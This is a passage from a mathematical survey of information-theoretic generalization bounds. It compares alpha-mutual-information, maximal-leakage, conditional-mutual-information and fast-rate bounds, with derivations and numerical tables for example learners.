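As $\alpha$ tends to 1, the information term decreases to the ordinary mutual information, but the factor in front of $\log(1/\delta)$ goes to infinity. This is because the exponent $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ in the previous inequality tends to 0, and any positive number raised to that exponent tends to 1. In the limit, the inequality bounds the probability of a large gap only by 1, however unlikely such a gap is under independence.

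A better proof could not remove the problem. A finite limit would give a bound with $I(W;Z)+C\log(1/\delta)$ under the root, for some constant $C$. For a memoriser with $q=0.001$, $I(W;Z)$ is about 100. The bound would have to be at least 1/2 for $\delta$ just below 0.001, so $C$ would have to be about 700 at $n=10{,}000$ and larger still for larger training sets.

At the other end, as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $I_\alpha$ becomes the maximal leakage

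$$\mathcal L(Z\to W)=\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P_W}\Bigl[\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{Z}\,e^{\imath(W,Z)}\Bigr],$$

where the essential supremum is the largest value over datasets, ignoring sets of probability zero. With finitely many hypotheses and datasets, it is $\log\sum_w\max_z P(w|z)$. The bound becomes

$$|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(\mathcal L(Z\to W)+\log\frac2\delta\Bigr)},$$

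so the confidence term is the same as for a hypothesis chosen without the data. A learner with $k$ possible outputs has a leakage of at most $\log k$, and the formula then reproduces the union bound for a finite class. Hellström and Durisi recover the leakage bound from their own framework with an extra $\log(2/\delta)$ under the root. They also note that the leakage is never larger than the maximum of the information density, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had used in an earlier bound.

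Leakage takes the maximum over datasets and depends only weakly on how often the learner behaves badly. For the memoriser it is about $194{,}200$, nearly twice the typical information density, because a dataset in which every label is 1 counts as much as an ordinary one. The probability $q$ of memorising enters only through $\log q$, so lowering $q$ from 0.05 to one in a million reduces the leakage by about 11. The bound remains above 3 even though the learner almost never memorises.

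### A data-processing bound over the data alone

Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, return to the yes-or-no question and replace the relative entropy with other divergences. For the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$, the data-processing inequality gives

$$P(E)\le Q(E)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}\exp\Bigl(\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(P\|Q)\Bigr),$$

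which has the same form as the inequality behind the $\alpha$-mutual-information bound. But the resulting theorem gives a different kind of guarantee. It covers a finite class with a prior $Q$ that gives every hypothesis a probability of at least $Q_{\min}>0$. For any $\alpha>1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set alone, every hypothesis $w$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\bigl(\hat L(w,Z)\,\|\,L(w)\bigr)\le\frac{\log(1/Q_{\min})+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

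Despite the framework's name, no posterior appears in this bound, and it involves no draw. It is a uniform bound.

In the proof, Guan and colleagues apply the inequality to the deterministic rule that returns whichever hypothesis has the largest divergence between training and population loss. The inequality holds for this rule even though nobody could run it, since it uses the unknown population losses. If the bound holds for the worst hypothesis on a dataset, it holds for every hypothesis on that dataset. The rule's Rényi divergence from the prior is at most $\log(1/Q_{\min})$, whichever hypothesis it returns.

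The starting point is a Chernoff bound for a single hypothesis, with $\log(1/\delta)/n$ on the right-hand side. It applies when the training loss is below the population loss, which is the case that matters for a guarantee. Covering the opposite case as well would add $\log 2$ to the numerator.

With a uniform prior and $\alpha$ going to infinity, the result becomes the Occam's razor bound, with $\log(1/Q(w))+\log(1/\delta)$ in the numerator. It can't improve on that bound for any prior, since $Q_{\min}$ is never larger than $Q(w)$ and $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ is above 1. Guan and colleagues report an improvement over the PAC-Bayesian bound for a posterior concentrated on one hypothesis, which has an additional $\log(2\sqrt n)$ term.

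They computed the bounds for a two-dimensional classification problem with 50 candidate classifiers, a uniform prior, $\delta=0.025$ and between 100 and 1,600 examples. At 1,600 examples, the upper bound on the binary relative entropy is 0.0048 in the Occam limit, 0.0075 in the PAC-Bayesian case and 0.0071 at $\alpha=2$, which corresponds to their version with the chi-squared divergence. That version is looser than the PAC-Bayesian bound below 400 examples and tighter above.

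### The bounds for one noisy learner

We can compare all the single-draw bounds on a simple learner that averages 10,000 vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with 100 independent coordinates. The learner then adds Gaussian noise to each coordinate of the average, with the same standard deviation as that coordinate has across datasets. The loss can be any function with values between 0 and 1.

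Each coordinate contributes half a bit, so $I(W;Z)$ is 50 bits, or 34.7 nats. The information density is close to Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 7.1. The $\alpha$-mutual information is $50\log(1+\alpha)$, and the expectation bound is 0.042.

The maximal leakage is infinite, because the average can in principle take any value. It becomes finite if the learner clips each coordinate of the average to a known interval before adding the noise. An interval of four standard deviations on either side of the true mean gives a leakage of 143, and the leakage row of the table assumes this clipping. Values above 1 in the table guarantee nothing.

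| Single-draw bound | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality on the mean absolute gap | 0.84 | 42 |
| Mutual information, Xu and Raginsky | 0.37 | 2.6 |
| Mutual information, Bassily and colleagues | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Mutual information, refined | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| Second moment | 0.065 | 0.134 |
| Eighth moment | 0.054 | 0.062 |
| Tail of the information density, best γ | 0.051 | 0.058 |
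| α-mutual information, best α | 0.052 | 0.058 |
| Maximal leakage, with clipping | 0.086 | 0.087 |

The refined mutual-information bound would need about 50 times as many examples to keep its value when $\delta$ falls from 0.05 to 0.001. The bound with $\alpha$-mutual information would need only 22% more. The leakage bound hardly changes, but its information term is much larger, and at both confidence levels it is looser than the bounds that use the tail or the eighth moment.

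The best $\alpha$ is 1.38 at $\delta=0.05$ and 1.60 at $\delta=0.001$. As with $\gamma$, choosing the best value adds no penalty to the bound, provided $I_\alpha$ is known. The bound is considerably looser when $\alpha$ is too small or too large. At $\delta=0.05$, it is 0.130 for $\alpha=1.01$ and 0.079 for $\alpha=10$.

For a draw with an average information density, Hellström and Durisi's corrected data-dependent bound is 0.046 at $\delta=0.05$ and 0.048 at $\delta=0.001$. Both values are smaller than any in the table, but the bound can be larger on unlucky draws.

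### Which of these a learner can compute

Most of these information measures average over training sets, so replacing the unknown marginal $P_W$ with a known prior does not make them computable. In practice, one looks for an upper bound that holds for any data distribution.

| Information measure | Guarantee | Growth as δ shrinks, under the root | Can the learner compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Single-draw or PAC-Bayesian | 1/δ | Only an upper limit, such as log k for k hypotheses |
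| t-th moment of the relative entropy | PAC-Bayesian | δ to the power −1/t | No |
| t-th central moment of the information density | Single-draw | δ to the power −1/t | No |
| Tail of the information density | Single-draw | Depends on the tail | No |
| α-mutual information | Single-draw | α/(α−1) · log(1/δ) | No, but leakage is an upper limit |
| Maximal leakage | Single-draw | log(1/δ) | Sometimes, from the range of the data and the noise |
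| Smallest prior probability | Uniform over a finite class | α/(α−1) · log(1/δ) | Yes |

Bassily and colleagues bound the mutual information $I(W;Z)$ by the largest value of $D(P(W|z)\,\|\,Q)$ over datasets $z$, which holds for any distribution $Q$. Since $Q$ appears only in the analysis, it may even depend on the answer the learner is meant to find.

Their example is the class of functions that equal 1 at a single point of a domain with $N$ points. The learner returns a random function among those that fit the examples. Suppose the training set has at most $N/2$ examples, and let $Q$ put half its weight on the true function and spread the rest evenly. If the special point is in the training set, the learner returns the true function, and the relative entropy is one bit. Otherwise, at least half the functions still fit, and the relative entropy is at most two bits. The information is therefore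 at most two bits however large the domain is.

For threshold functions on $N$ ordered points, the same learner's information is at most about $\log\log N$ bits. Some growth with $N$ is unavoidable, since Bassily and colleagues prove that every learner that returns a threshold fitting all its examples has information of at least order $(\log\log N)/n^2$ on some distribution.

For the Gibbs posterior, the choice of measure affects the bound more than the learner does. Xu and Raginsky use differential privacy to show that the posterior's mutual information is at most $2\lambda$ for a loss between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the expectation bound is 0.10, while a direct argument they cite gives $\lambda/(2n)=0.005$. With the same limit on mutual information, the refined tail bound is 0.45 at $\delta=0.05$ and 3.2 at $\delta=0.001$.

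Replacing the entire training set changes the average loss of any hypothesis by at most 1, and so changes the posterior density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{2\lambda}$. The information density is therefore at most $2\lambda$ everywhere, not only on average, and the maximal leakage is also at most $2\lambda$. The leakage bound gives 0.101 at $\delta=0.05$ and 0.102 at $\delta=0.001$, and computing it requires only $\lambda$, $n$ and $\delta$.

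## The random-subset setting and rates of order 1/n

The memoriser's mutual information is about ten nats per training example, because the function it returns records which of $10^{12}$ possible inputs were in the training set. With real-valued inputs it would be infinite. But how badly a learner overfits an example depends little on the length of the description needed to specify it. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, proposed a measure that excludes this description length. It measures how well an observer who already has a list of candidate examples could tell from the hypothesis which of them the learner used.

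### 2n examples and n coins

The random-subset setting starts with $2n$ independent examples $\tilde Z=(\tilde Z_1,\dots,\tilde Z_{2n})$ from the data distribution, arranged in pairs $(\tilde Z_i,\tilde Z_{i+n})$. For each pair, a fair coin toss $S_i$ determines which member goes into the training set $Z_S$. The learner receives only these $n$ examples, and the other $n$ form a held-out set. Since the coin tosses are independent of the examples, $Z_S$ is an ordinary sample of size $n$, and the learning problem is the same as before.

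Write $\hat L(W)$ for the training loss, the average over $Z_S$, and $T(W)$ for the test loss, the average over the held-out set. $\hat L(P)$ and $T(P)$ are their averages over the posterior $P=P(W|Z_S)$. Losses lie between 0 and 1 throughout. The **conditional information density** is

$$\imath(W,S|\tilde Z)=\log\frac{P(W|Z_S)}{P(W|\tilde Z)},\qquad P(W|\tilde Z)=2^{-n}\sum_{s\in\{0,1\}^n}P(W|\tilde Z_s),$$

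with densities relative to a common measure where the hypotheses are continuous. Its mean is the **conditional mutual information** (CMI), $I(W;S|\tilde Z)$.

Hellström and colleagues trace the idea to Jean-Yves Audibert in 2004 and to Catoni in 2007. Both used "almost exchangeable" priors, which stay the same when the two members of a pair swap places.

### At most one bit per example

The sum that defines $P(W|\tilde Z)$ includes the term for the actual coin tosses, so $P(W|\tilde Z)$ is at least $2^{-n}P(W|Z_S)$. The conditional information density is therefore at most $n\log2$ at every draw, and so is the CMI. This holds even for a deterministic learner with real-valued weights, whose ordinary mutual information is usually infinite.

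A learner that reveals $k$ of its training examples and nothing about the rest has a CMI of $k$ bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou give an example with threshold functions, which label a number 1 if it is at or above some threshold. Their learner returns the smallest training input with label 1 as its threshold. If the inputs are continuous, the threshold carries infinite information about the training set. But for someone who knows all $2n$ examples, there are few likely candidates. The smallest positive input among the $2n$ is the threshold with probability 1/2, the next one usually with probability 1/4, and so on. The entropy of this choice is below two bits for every $n$.

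In the memoriser with the internal coin, the memorised function equals 1 only on training inputs with label 1, so it reveals $S_i$ for every pair except those in which both labels are 0, or three quarters of the pairs. With $n=10{,}000$, the conditional information density is about $7{,}500\log2\approx5{,}200$ when the learner memorises and 0 otherwise. At $q=0.05$ the CMI is about 260, compared with a mutual information of 5,030. The two are related by

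$$I(W;Z_S)=I(W;\tilde Z)+I(W;S|\tilde Z),$$

so the remaining 4,770 nats only describe the $2n$ examples and say nothing about which half the learner used.

### A prior that depends on all 2n examples

In the standard setting, the proofs average over the training set for a fixed hypothesis, so the prior must be independent of the training set. Here the proofs hold all $2n$ examples fixed and average over the coins, so a prior $Q(W|\tilde Z)$ may depend on every example, including the training examples, as long as it is independent of the coins.

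The best prior on average is $P(W|\tilde Z)$, but computing it would take $2^n$ runs of the learner. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Fast-Rate Loss Bounds via Conditional Information Measures with Applications to Neural Networks*, approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the average weights of ten networks, each trained on a different subset of the $2n$ examples.

The learner must not use this prior as a regulariser, because the prior depends on the held-out examples. Those examples would then influence the hypothesis, and the average loss on them would no longer be a test loss. Hellström and colleagues see this as a practical disadvantage compared with splitting the training set, where the learner can use all the data and minimise the bound directly. They consider the random-subset approach better suited to understanding a learning algorithm than to certifying a particular model.

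### Bounds in expectation

Averaged over everything, the test loss equals the population loss, because the hypothesis is independent of the held-out examples given the training set. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a slow and a fast bound:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[L(W)-\hat L(W)]\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;S|\tilde Z)}{n}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[L(W)]\le2\,\mathbb{E}[\hat L(W)]+\frac{3\,I(W;S|\tilde Z)}{n}.$$

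The $2n$ examples are hypothetical in these bounds. Nobody has to collect the held-out half, which appears only in the analysis.

The slow bound has the same form as Xu and Raginsky's, with $\sigma=1$ in place of $\sigma=1/2$, because the difference between two losses ranges from $-1$ to $1$. It is therefore tighter than theirs only if the CMI is less than a quarter of the mutual information. The memoriser with $q=0.05$ easily meets this condition, and the bound on its expected gap falls from 0.50 to 0.23. The fast bound is useless for this learner because it doubles the expected training loss, which is 0.475.

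The CMI, like the mutual information, cannot give a high-probability bound by itself. Steinke and Zakynthinou note that bounds based on the CMI alone cannot guarantee a failure probability much below CMI$/n$.

### Slow tail bounds

For a logarithmic dependence on $\delta$, one again keeps the information measure at the actual data or draw. With the hypothesis and the $2n$ examples fixed, $T-\hat L$ is an average of $n$ independent terms between $-1$ and 1, each with mean zero over its coin. It is therefore $1/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian. The squared-gap argument that Hellström and Durisi used to repair their earlier bounds gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $2n$ examples and the coins,

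$$T(P)\le\hat L(P)+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\Bigl(D\bigl(P(W|Z_S)\,\|\,Q(W|\tilde Z)\bigr)+\log\frac{\sqrt n}{\delta}\Bigr)} .$$

The single-draw version replaces the relative entropy with $\imath_Q=\log\frac{dP(W|Z_S)}{dQ(W|\tilde Z)}$ and the averages with $T(W)$ and $\hat L(W)$. Its probability also includes the draw of $W$.

### Deriving the fast tail bounds

The fast bounds compare the test loss with a multiple $\gamma>1$ of the training loss. Fix a hypothesis and all $2n$ examples, and consider one pair with losses $a$ and $b$. The coin decides which is the test loss $X$ and which is the training loss $\bar X$. Let $\lambda>0$ and $c=e^\lambda-1-\lambda$. For every $y\le\lambda$,

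$$e^y\le1+y+\frac{c}{\lambda^2}y^2 .$$

Set $y=\lambda(X-\gamma\bar X)$, which is at most $\lambda$ because losses lie between 0 and 1. Averaging over the coin gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda(X-\gamma\bar X)}\bigr]\le1+\frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)}{2}(a+b)+\frac c2\bigl[(a-\gamma b)^2+(b-\gamma a)^2\bigr].$$

Now expand the squares, drop the negative term $-4\gamma ab$ and use $a^2\le a$ and $b^2\le b$. The right side is then at most

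$$1+\frac{a+b}{2}\Bigl[\lambda(1-\gamma)+(e^\lambda-1-\lambda)(1+\gamma^2)\Bigr].$$

This is at most 1 whenever the expression in square brackets is not positive, which is the condition that Hellström and Durisi impose on $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. (Their printed proof omits the factor $(a+b)/2$. That makes one intermediate inequality false when $a=b=0$, but the conclusion is correct.)

The coins are independent, so multiplying over the $n$ pairs gives $\mathbb{E}_S[e^{\lambda n(T(w)-\gamma\hat L(w))}]\le1$. As in the standard setting, averaging over the prior and changing the measure leads to

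$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\exp\bigl(\lambda n\,(T(W)-\gamma\hat L(W))-\imath_Q\bigr)\Bigr]\le1 .$$

The PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds then follow as before, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$T(P)\le\gamma\hat L(P)+\frac{D\bigl(P(W|Z_S)\|Q(W|\tilde Z)\bigr)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n},$$

$$T(W)\le\gamma\hat L(W)+\frac{\imath_Q+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

The corresponding bound in expectation, with $Q=P(W|\tilde Z)$, $\gamma=2$ and $\lambda=1/3$, is Steinke and Zakynthinou's fast bound.

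### Linear and squared exponents

In the slow derivation, the exponent contains $n(T-\hat L)^2/2$, so Markov's inequality gives a bound of order information$/n$ on the squared gap $(T-\hat L)^2$. Taking the square root gives the slow rate, $\sqrt{\text{information}/n}$. In the fast derivation, the exponent contains $\lambda n(T-\gamma\hat L)$, which is not squared, so dividing by $\lambda n$ gives a bound of order information$/n$ directly.

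A linear exponent also needs $\gamma>1$ to give a rate of order $1/n$. At $\gamma=1$ the expression in square brackets becomes $2(e^\lambda-1-\lambda)$, which is positive for every $\lambda>0$. The random fluctuations of $n(T-\hat L)$ then make the exponential average grow exponentially in $n$ unless $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which brings back the slow rate. With $\gamma>1$, the extra multiple of the training loss makes the average of $T-\gamma\hat L$ over the coins negative, by an amount proportional to $a+b$ for each pair. The fluctuations of a pair are also at most proportional to $a+b$, because small losses can't fluctuate much, so the two effects can cancel for a constant $\lambda$.

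The condition is a quadratic inequality in $\gamma$,

$$c\gamma^2-\lambda\gamma+(e^\lambda-1)\le0,$$

and has a solution only if $\lambda^2\ge4(e^\lambda-1)(e^\lambda-1-\lambda)$, which limits $\lambda$ to about 0.365. The table gives the smallest $\gamma$ allowed for several values of $\lambda$.

| λ | Factor on information/n (1/λ) | Smallest factor on the training loss (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.05 |
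| 0.1 | 10 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.58 |
| 1/2.98 | 2.98 | 1.794 |
| 0.36 | 2.78 | 2.11 |

Hellström and Durisi use $\lambda=1/2.98$ and $\gamma=1.795$ in their experiments. For small $\lambda$, the smallest allowed $\gamma$ is about $1+\lambda$. Let $B$ be the information and confidence terms divided by $n$. The bound then exceeds the training loss $\hat L$ by about $\lambda\hat L+B/\lambda$, which the best $\lambda$ reduces to $2\sqrt{\hat LB}$. A good choice of $\lambda$ thus gives a bound between the slow and fast rates, depending on the training loss. In the tail bounds, however, choosing among $k$ pairs $(\lambda,\gamma)$ after seeing the data adds $\log k$ to the numerator, as before.

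### Zero training loss

If the learner interpolates, meaning that it fits its training set perfectly, $\lambda$ can be as large as $\log2\approx0.69$, about twice the limit above.

The proof considers the quantity that equals $e^{\lambda nT}$ if the training loss is zero and 0 otherwise. Fix the hypothesis and the $2n$ examples again. If both losses in a pair are zero, the pair contributes a factor of 1. If exactly one is positive, the coin puts it in the training set half the time, which makes the whole quantity 0, and otherwise the pair contributes at most $e^\lambda$. The average is at most $e^\lambda/2$, which is 1 at $\lambda=\log2$. If both are positive, the training loss can't be zero. The average over all the coins is therefore at most 1, and the single-draw bound becomes

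$$T(W)\le\frac{\imath_Q+\log(1/\delta)}{n\log2}.$$

The PAC-Bayesian version has the relative entropy in the numerator, and the expectation version is $\mathbb{E}[L(W)]\le I(W;S|\tilde Z)/(n\log2)$. Hellström and Durisi state their tail bounds for $Q=P(W|\tilde Z)$, but this argument works for any prior independent of the coins. The argument also covers learners that interpolate only on some runs, because the single-draw bound applies whenever the drawn hypothesis has zero training loss.

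The constant cannot be improved. Every learner has CMI at most $n\log2$, and at that value the expectation bound equals 1. If the constant were larger, the theorem would imply a population loss below 1 for every interpolating learner, however badly it generalised.

### When the fast bound is lower

Ignoring small differences between their confidence terms, the slow bound is $\hat L+\sqrt{2B}$ and the fast bound with Hellström and Durisi's constants is $1.795\,\hat L+2.98\,B$. The fast bound is lower when

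$$0.795\,\hat L<\sqrt{2B}-2.98\,B .$$

At zero training loss this means $B<2/2.98^2\approx0.225$. The right side is never larger than 0.168, so the fast bound cannot be lower once the training loss exceeds 0.211. For training losses between 0 and 0.211, the fast bound is lower only when $B$ lies between a lower and an upper limit.

| Training loss | Values of B for which the fast bound is lower |
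|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.225 |
| 0.02 | 0.00013 to 0.214 |
| 0.05 | 0.0009 to 0.198 |
| 0.1 | 0.0042 to 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 0.033 to 0.085 |
| above 0.211 | none |

The lower limits mean that, at a fixed positive training loss, the slow bound is again tighter than the fast one once $n$ is large enough. As $B$ tends to zero, the slow bound tends to the training loss, while the fast bound tends to 1.795 times the training loss.

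Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, prove a bound that avoids a fixed $\gamma$. With the hypothesis and the examples fixed, the mean of the training loss over the coins is $(\hat L+T)/2$, the average loss on all $2n$ examples. Comparing the training loss with this mean through the binary relative entropy gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

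$$\mathrm{kl}\Bigl(\hat L(P)\,\Big\|\,\frac{\hat L(P)+T(P)}{2}\Bigr)\le\frac{D+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}.$$

They state it with a smaller information term $D$, based on the losses, but it also holds with the relative entropy between the posterior and the prior. The next table shows the values of the bounds for a relative entropy of 500, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Bound on the test loss | Training loss 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
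|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.319 | 0.339 | 0.419 | 0.619 |
| Fast, γ = 1.795 | 0.150 | 0.186 | 0.329 | 0.688 |
| Binary relative entropy | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.343 | 0.612 |
| Zero training loss, λ = log 2 | 0.073 | – | – | – |

In the standard setting, with the same relative entropy and a training loss of 0.02, the Maurer–Langford–Seeger bound on the population loss was 0.100. The random-subset bounds are better only if the more informed prior makes the relative entropy much smaller.

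### How the information grows with n

A bound of order information$/n$ falls like $1/n$ only if the information stays constant. If the information grows like $\sqrt n$, the fast bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$ and the slow one like $n^{-1/4}$. If it grows in proportion to $n$, neither bound improves with more data. With a relative entropy of $0.05n$, for example, the fast bound for an interpolating learner stays at about 0.15 as $n$ grows.

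Steinke and Zakynthinou's results cover a range of cases:

- A learner that is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$-differentially private has a CMI of at most $\varepsilon n$. At a fixed privacy level this limit is linear in $n$, so it doesn't imply any rate.
- For every class of binary classifiers with VC dimension $d$, some learner that minimises the training loss has a CMI of at most $d\log n+2$.
- For parity functions of $d$ bits with uniformly distributed inputs, the CMI of any learner that fits its data is at most of order $n2^{d-n}$. It tends to zero because the data soon rule out every function except the right one.

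With $d=10$, the second result bounds the CMI by 94 at $n=10{,}000$ and by 140 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. If the learner interpolates, the corresponding bounds in expectation are 0.014 and 0.0002. The slow bound falls only from 0.137 to 0.017 between the same sample sizes.

The interpolation bound also implies that the CMI is at least $n\log2$ times the expected population loss. If the population loss of an interpolating learner levels off at 1%, its CMI must therefore grow at least as fast as $0.0069n$. The bound can fall like $1/n$ only for learners whose population loss falls at least that fast.

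Some problems allow faster rates without a training loss near zero. Hellström and colleagues present a simplified version of a result by Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, in which the information term is of order $(\text{information}/n)^{1/(2-\beta)}$. This version assumes that when a hypothesis is nearly as good as the best one on average, its losses on individual examples are also close to the best one's, and the exponent $\beta$ describes how close. Every bounded loss satisfies the assumption with $\beta=0$, which gives the slow rate, and smooth losses such as the squared loss allow $\beta=1$. The confidence term in the simplified version still falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

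### From the test loss to the population loss

The tail bounds limit the loss on $n$ particular held-out examples. Evaluating a data-dependent bound requires having those examples, and anyone who has them can measure this loss directly. The bounds are therefore mainly useful for testing whether an information measure accounts for a learner's generalisation.

A guarantee for new data requires one more step. Given the training set and the drawn hypothesis, the held-out examples are independent draws from the data distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Hellström and Durisi use it to convert a bound on $|T-\hat L|$ into one on the population gap, by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/2$ and adding

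$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For an upper bound alone, $\log(2/\delta)$ is enough. The added term is of order $1/\sqrt n$ even if the test loss is tiny, so for large $n$ it dominates a bound of order $1/n$ and the sum decreases only at the slower rate $1/\sqrt n$.

A relative deviation bound, in which the allowed deviation shrinks with the loss, keeps the fast rate. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the Chernoff bound gives $\mathrm{kl}(T\|L)\le\varepsilon$ whenever $T<L$, where $\varepsilon=\log(2/\delta)/n$. Relaxing this in the same way as the Maurer–Langford–Seeger bound gives

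$$L(W)\le T(W)+\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,T(W)}+2\varepsilon .$$

If $T$ is of order $1/n$, so is every term on the right. The same inequality holds for posterior averages, because the average loss on each held-out example also lies between 0 and 1.

The results below are for an interpolating learner with a relative entropy of 500 and $\delta=0.05$, where each step has a failure probability of 0.025.

| n | Limit on test loss | Population loss, Hoeffding | Population loss, relative deviation |
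|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0727 | 0.0862 | 0.0807 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00073 | 0.00208 | 0.00081 |

The difference is small with 10,000 examples, but with a million, Hoeffding's inequality nearly triples the bound, while the relative deviation bound raises it by 11%.

### Conditional leakage

The data-independent bounds have counterparts in this setting too. Conditional maximal leakage is

$$\mathcal L(S\to W|\tilde Z)=\log\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\tilde Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|\tilde Z)}\Bigl[\max_{S}e^{\imath(W,S|\tilde Z)}\Bigr],$$

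and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the examples, the coins and the draw,

$$|T(W)-\hat L(W)|\le\sqrt{\frac2n\Bigl(\mathcal L(S\to W|\tilde Z)+\log\frac2\delta\Bigr)} .$$

A version with conditional $\alpha$-mutual information has the same form as its unconditional counterpart.

Hellström and Durisi prove that conditional leakage never exceeds ordinary leakage, and it is also at most $n\log2$. But for losses between 0 and 1, the test-loss bound multiplies conditional leakage by a factor four times as large as the one in the ordinary leakage bound. Conditioning therefore helps only if it reduces the leakage to less than about a quarter of its ordinary value. For the memoriser with $q=0.05$, it reduces the leakage from 194,200 to about 6,930, but the bound is still 1.18 because leakage allows for the worst possible set of $2n$ examples.

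### Information in the losses

The CMI can be large for reasons unrelated to generalisation. Steinke and Zakynthinou observe that a learner with several equally good hypotheses can encode the training set in its choice among them. A learner could also write its training set into the insignificant digits of its weights, which would raise the CMI to its maximum, $n\log2$, but hardly change the predictions. Ordinary training can reach this maximum without deliberate encoding if it is deterministic and returns even slightly different weights for each of the $2^n$ possible training sets.

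The proofs, however, use the hypothesis only through its losses on the $2n$ examples. Let $\Lambda$ be the vector of these losses. Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed the **evaluated CMI**, $I(\Lambda;S|\tilde Z)$, which can replace $I(W;S|\tilde Z)$ in the bounds. Processing $W$ into losses cannot add information about the coins, so the replacement never makes a bound worse. Later work went further and used only the differences $\Delta_i$ between the two losses in each pair:

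$$I(\Delta;S)\le I(\Lambda;S)\le I(\Lambda;S|\tilde Z)\le I(W;S|\tilde Z).$$

The smaller measures apply only to the loss function used to compute them, whereas a limit on the CMI covers every bounded loss.

For an interpolating learner with 0–1 loss, Hellström and colleagues present an exact formula by Wang and Mao:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(W)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{I(\Delta_i;S_i)}{\log2}.$$

In each pair, the training member always has loss 0. If the held-out member has loss 1, the difference between the two losses determines the coin. Otherwise the difference is 0 and gives no information about the coin. The information the difference gives about the coin is therefore $\log2$ times the probability of a test error.

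A learner that always memorises shows the difference between these measures. Its CMI is $0.75\,n\log2$, so the expectation bound is 0.75, but the population loss is only 1/2. The evaluated CMI is no smaller, because someone who knows the labels can still identify the training example in three quarters of the pairs. The loss differences alone identify it in only half of the pairs, so the formula based on them gives exactly 1/2.

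The 2022 paper by Hellström and Durisi extends the evaluated approach to tail bounds. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the examples and the coins,

$$T(P)\le\hat L(P)+\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}\Bigl(D\bigl(P(\Lambda|\tilde Z,S)\,\|\,P(\Lambda|\tilde Z)\bigr)+\log\frac{\sqrt n}{\delta}\Bigr)},$$

and the same relative entropy can serve as $D$ in the bound with the binary relative entropy above. A single-draw version also exists, under a stronger assumption of absolute continuity. The fast bounds allow the same replacement, because their proofs also use only the losses.

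These bounds extend the VC result to all learners that choose a hypothesis from the class, including those whose choice encodes the training set. For binary classifiers with VC dimension $d$, there are at most $(2en/d)^d$ possible loss vectors on the $2n$ examples. Hellström and Durisi show that the relative entropy between the loss distributions is at most $d\log(2en/d)+\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their proof also covers more than two labels, with the Natarajan dimension in place of the VC dimension. With $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$, zero training loss and an overall $\delta$ of 0.05, their bound on the test loss is 0.020. With a million examples, it is 0.0003.

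Outside such classes, the tail bounds are much harder to compute than the expectation bounds. An expectation bound can add up the information from one pair at a time, and one can estimate each term by training on many random subsets and recording the losses on that pair. The tail bounds require the distribution of the whole loss vector, which may take a different value for each of the $2^n$ outcomes of the coins. A tail bound that uses one pair at a time is usually loose. Hellström and Durisi cite an example with a factor of $1/\delta$ and a term that stays constant as $n$ grows.

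## Cases in which information-based bounds fail

Expectation bounds can add up the information that the hypothesis carries about each example separately. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this approach cannot work for tail bounds. Other results concern easy learning problems in which the usual information measures grow without limit.

### One example at a time

In 2020 Yuheng Bu, Shaofeng Zou and Venugopal Veeravalli proved, for a $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian loss,

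$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\bigr|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_i)} .$$

The proof uses the linearity of expectation to write the expected gap as the average of the $n$ terms $\mathbb{E}[L(W)-\ell(W,Z_i)]$, each of which depends only on the joint distribution of $W$ and $Z_i$. Because the training examples are independent, the $n$ terms $I(W;Z_i)$ add up to at most $I(W;Z)$, and often to far less.

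*Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) gives the example of a learner that returns the average of $n$ draws from a Gaussian with variance 1. The loss is the squared distance between this average and an example, capped at 1. The learner is deterministic and its output is continuous, so the mutual information $I(W;Z)$ between the output and the full sample is infinite. But each example $Z_i$ has little influence on the average, so $I(W;Z_i)$ is about $1/(2n)$. For $n=10{,}000$, the bound based on $I(W;Z_i)$ is 0.005.

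### A learner that is independent of every example

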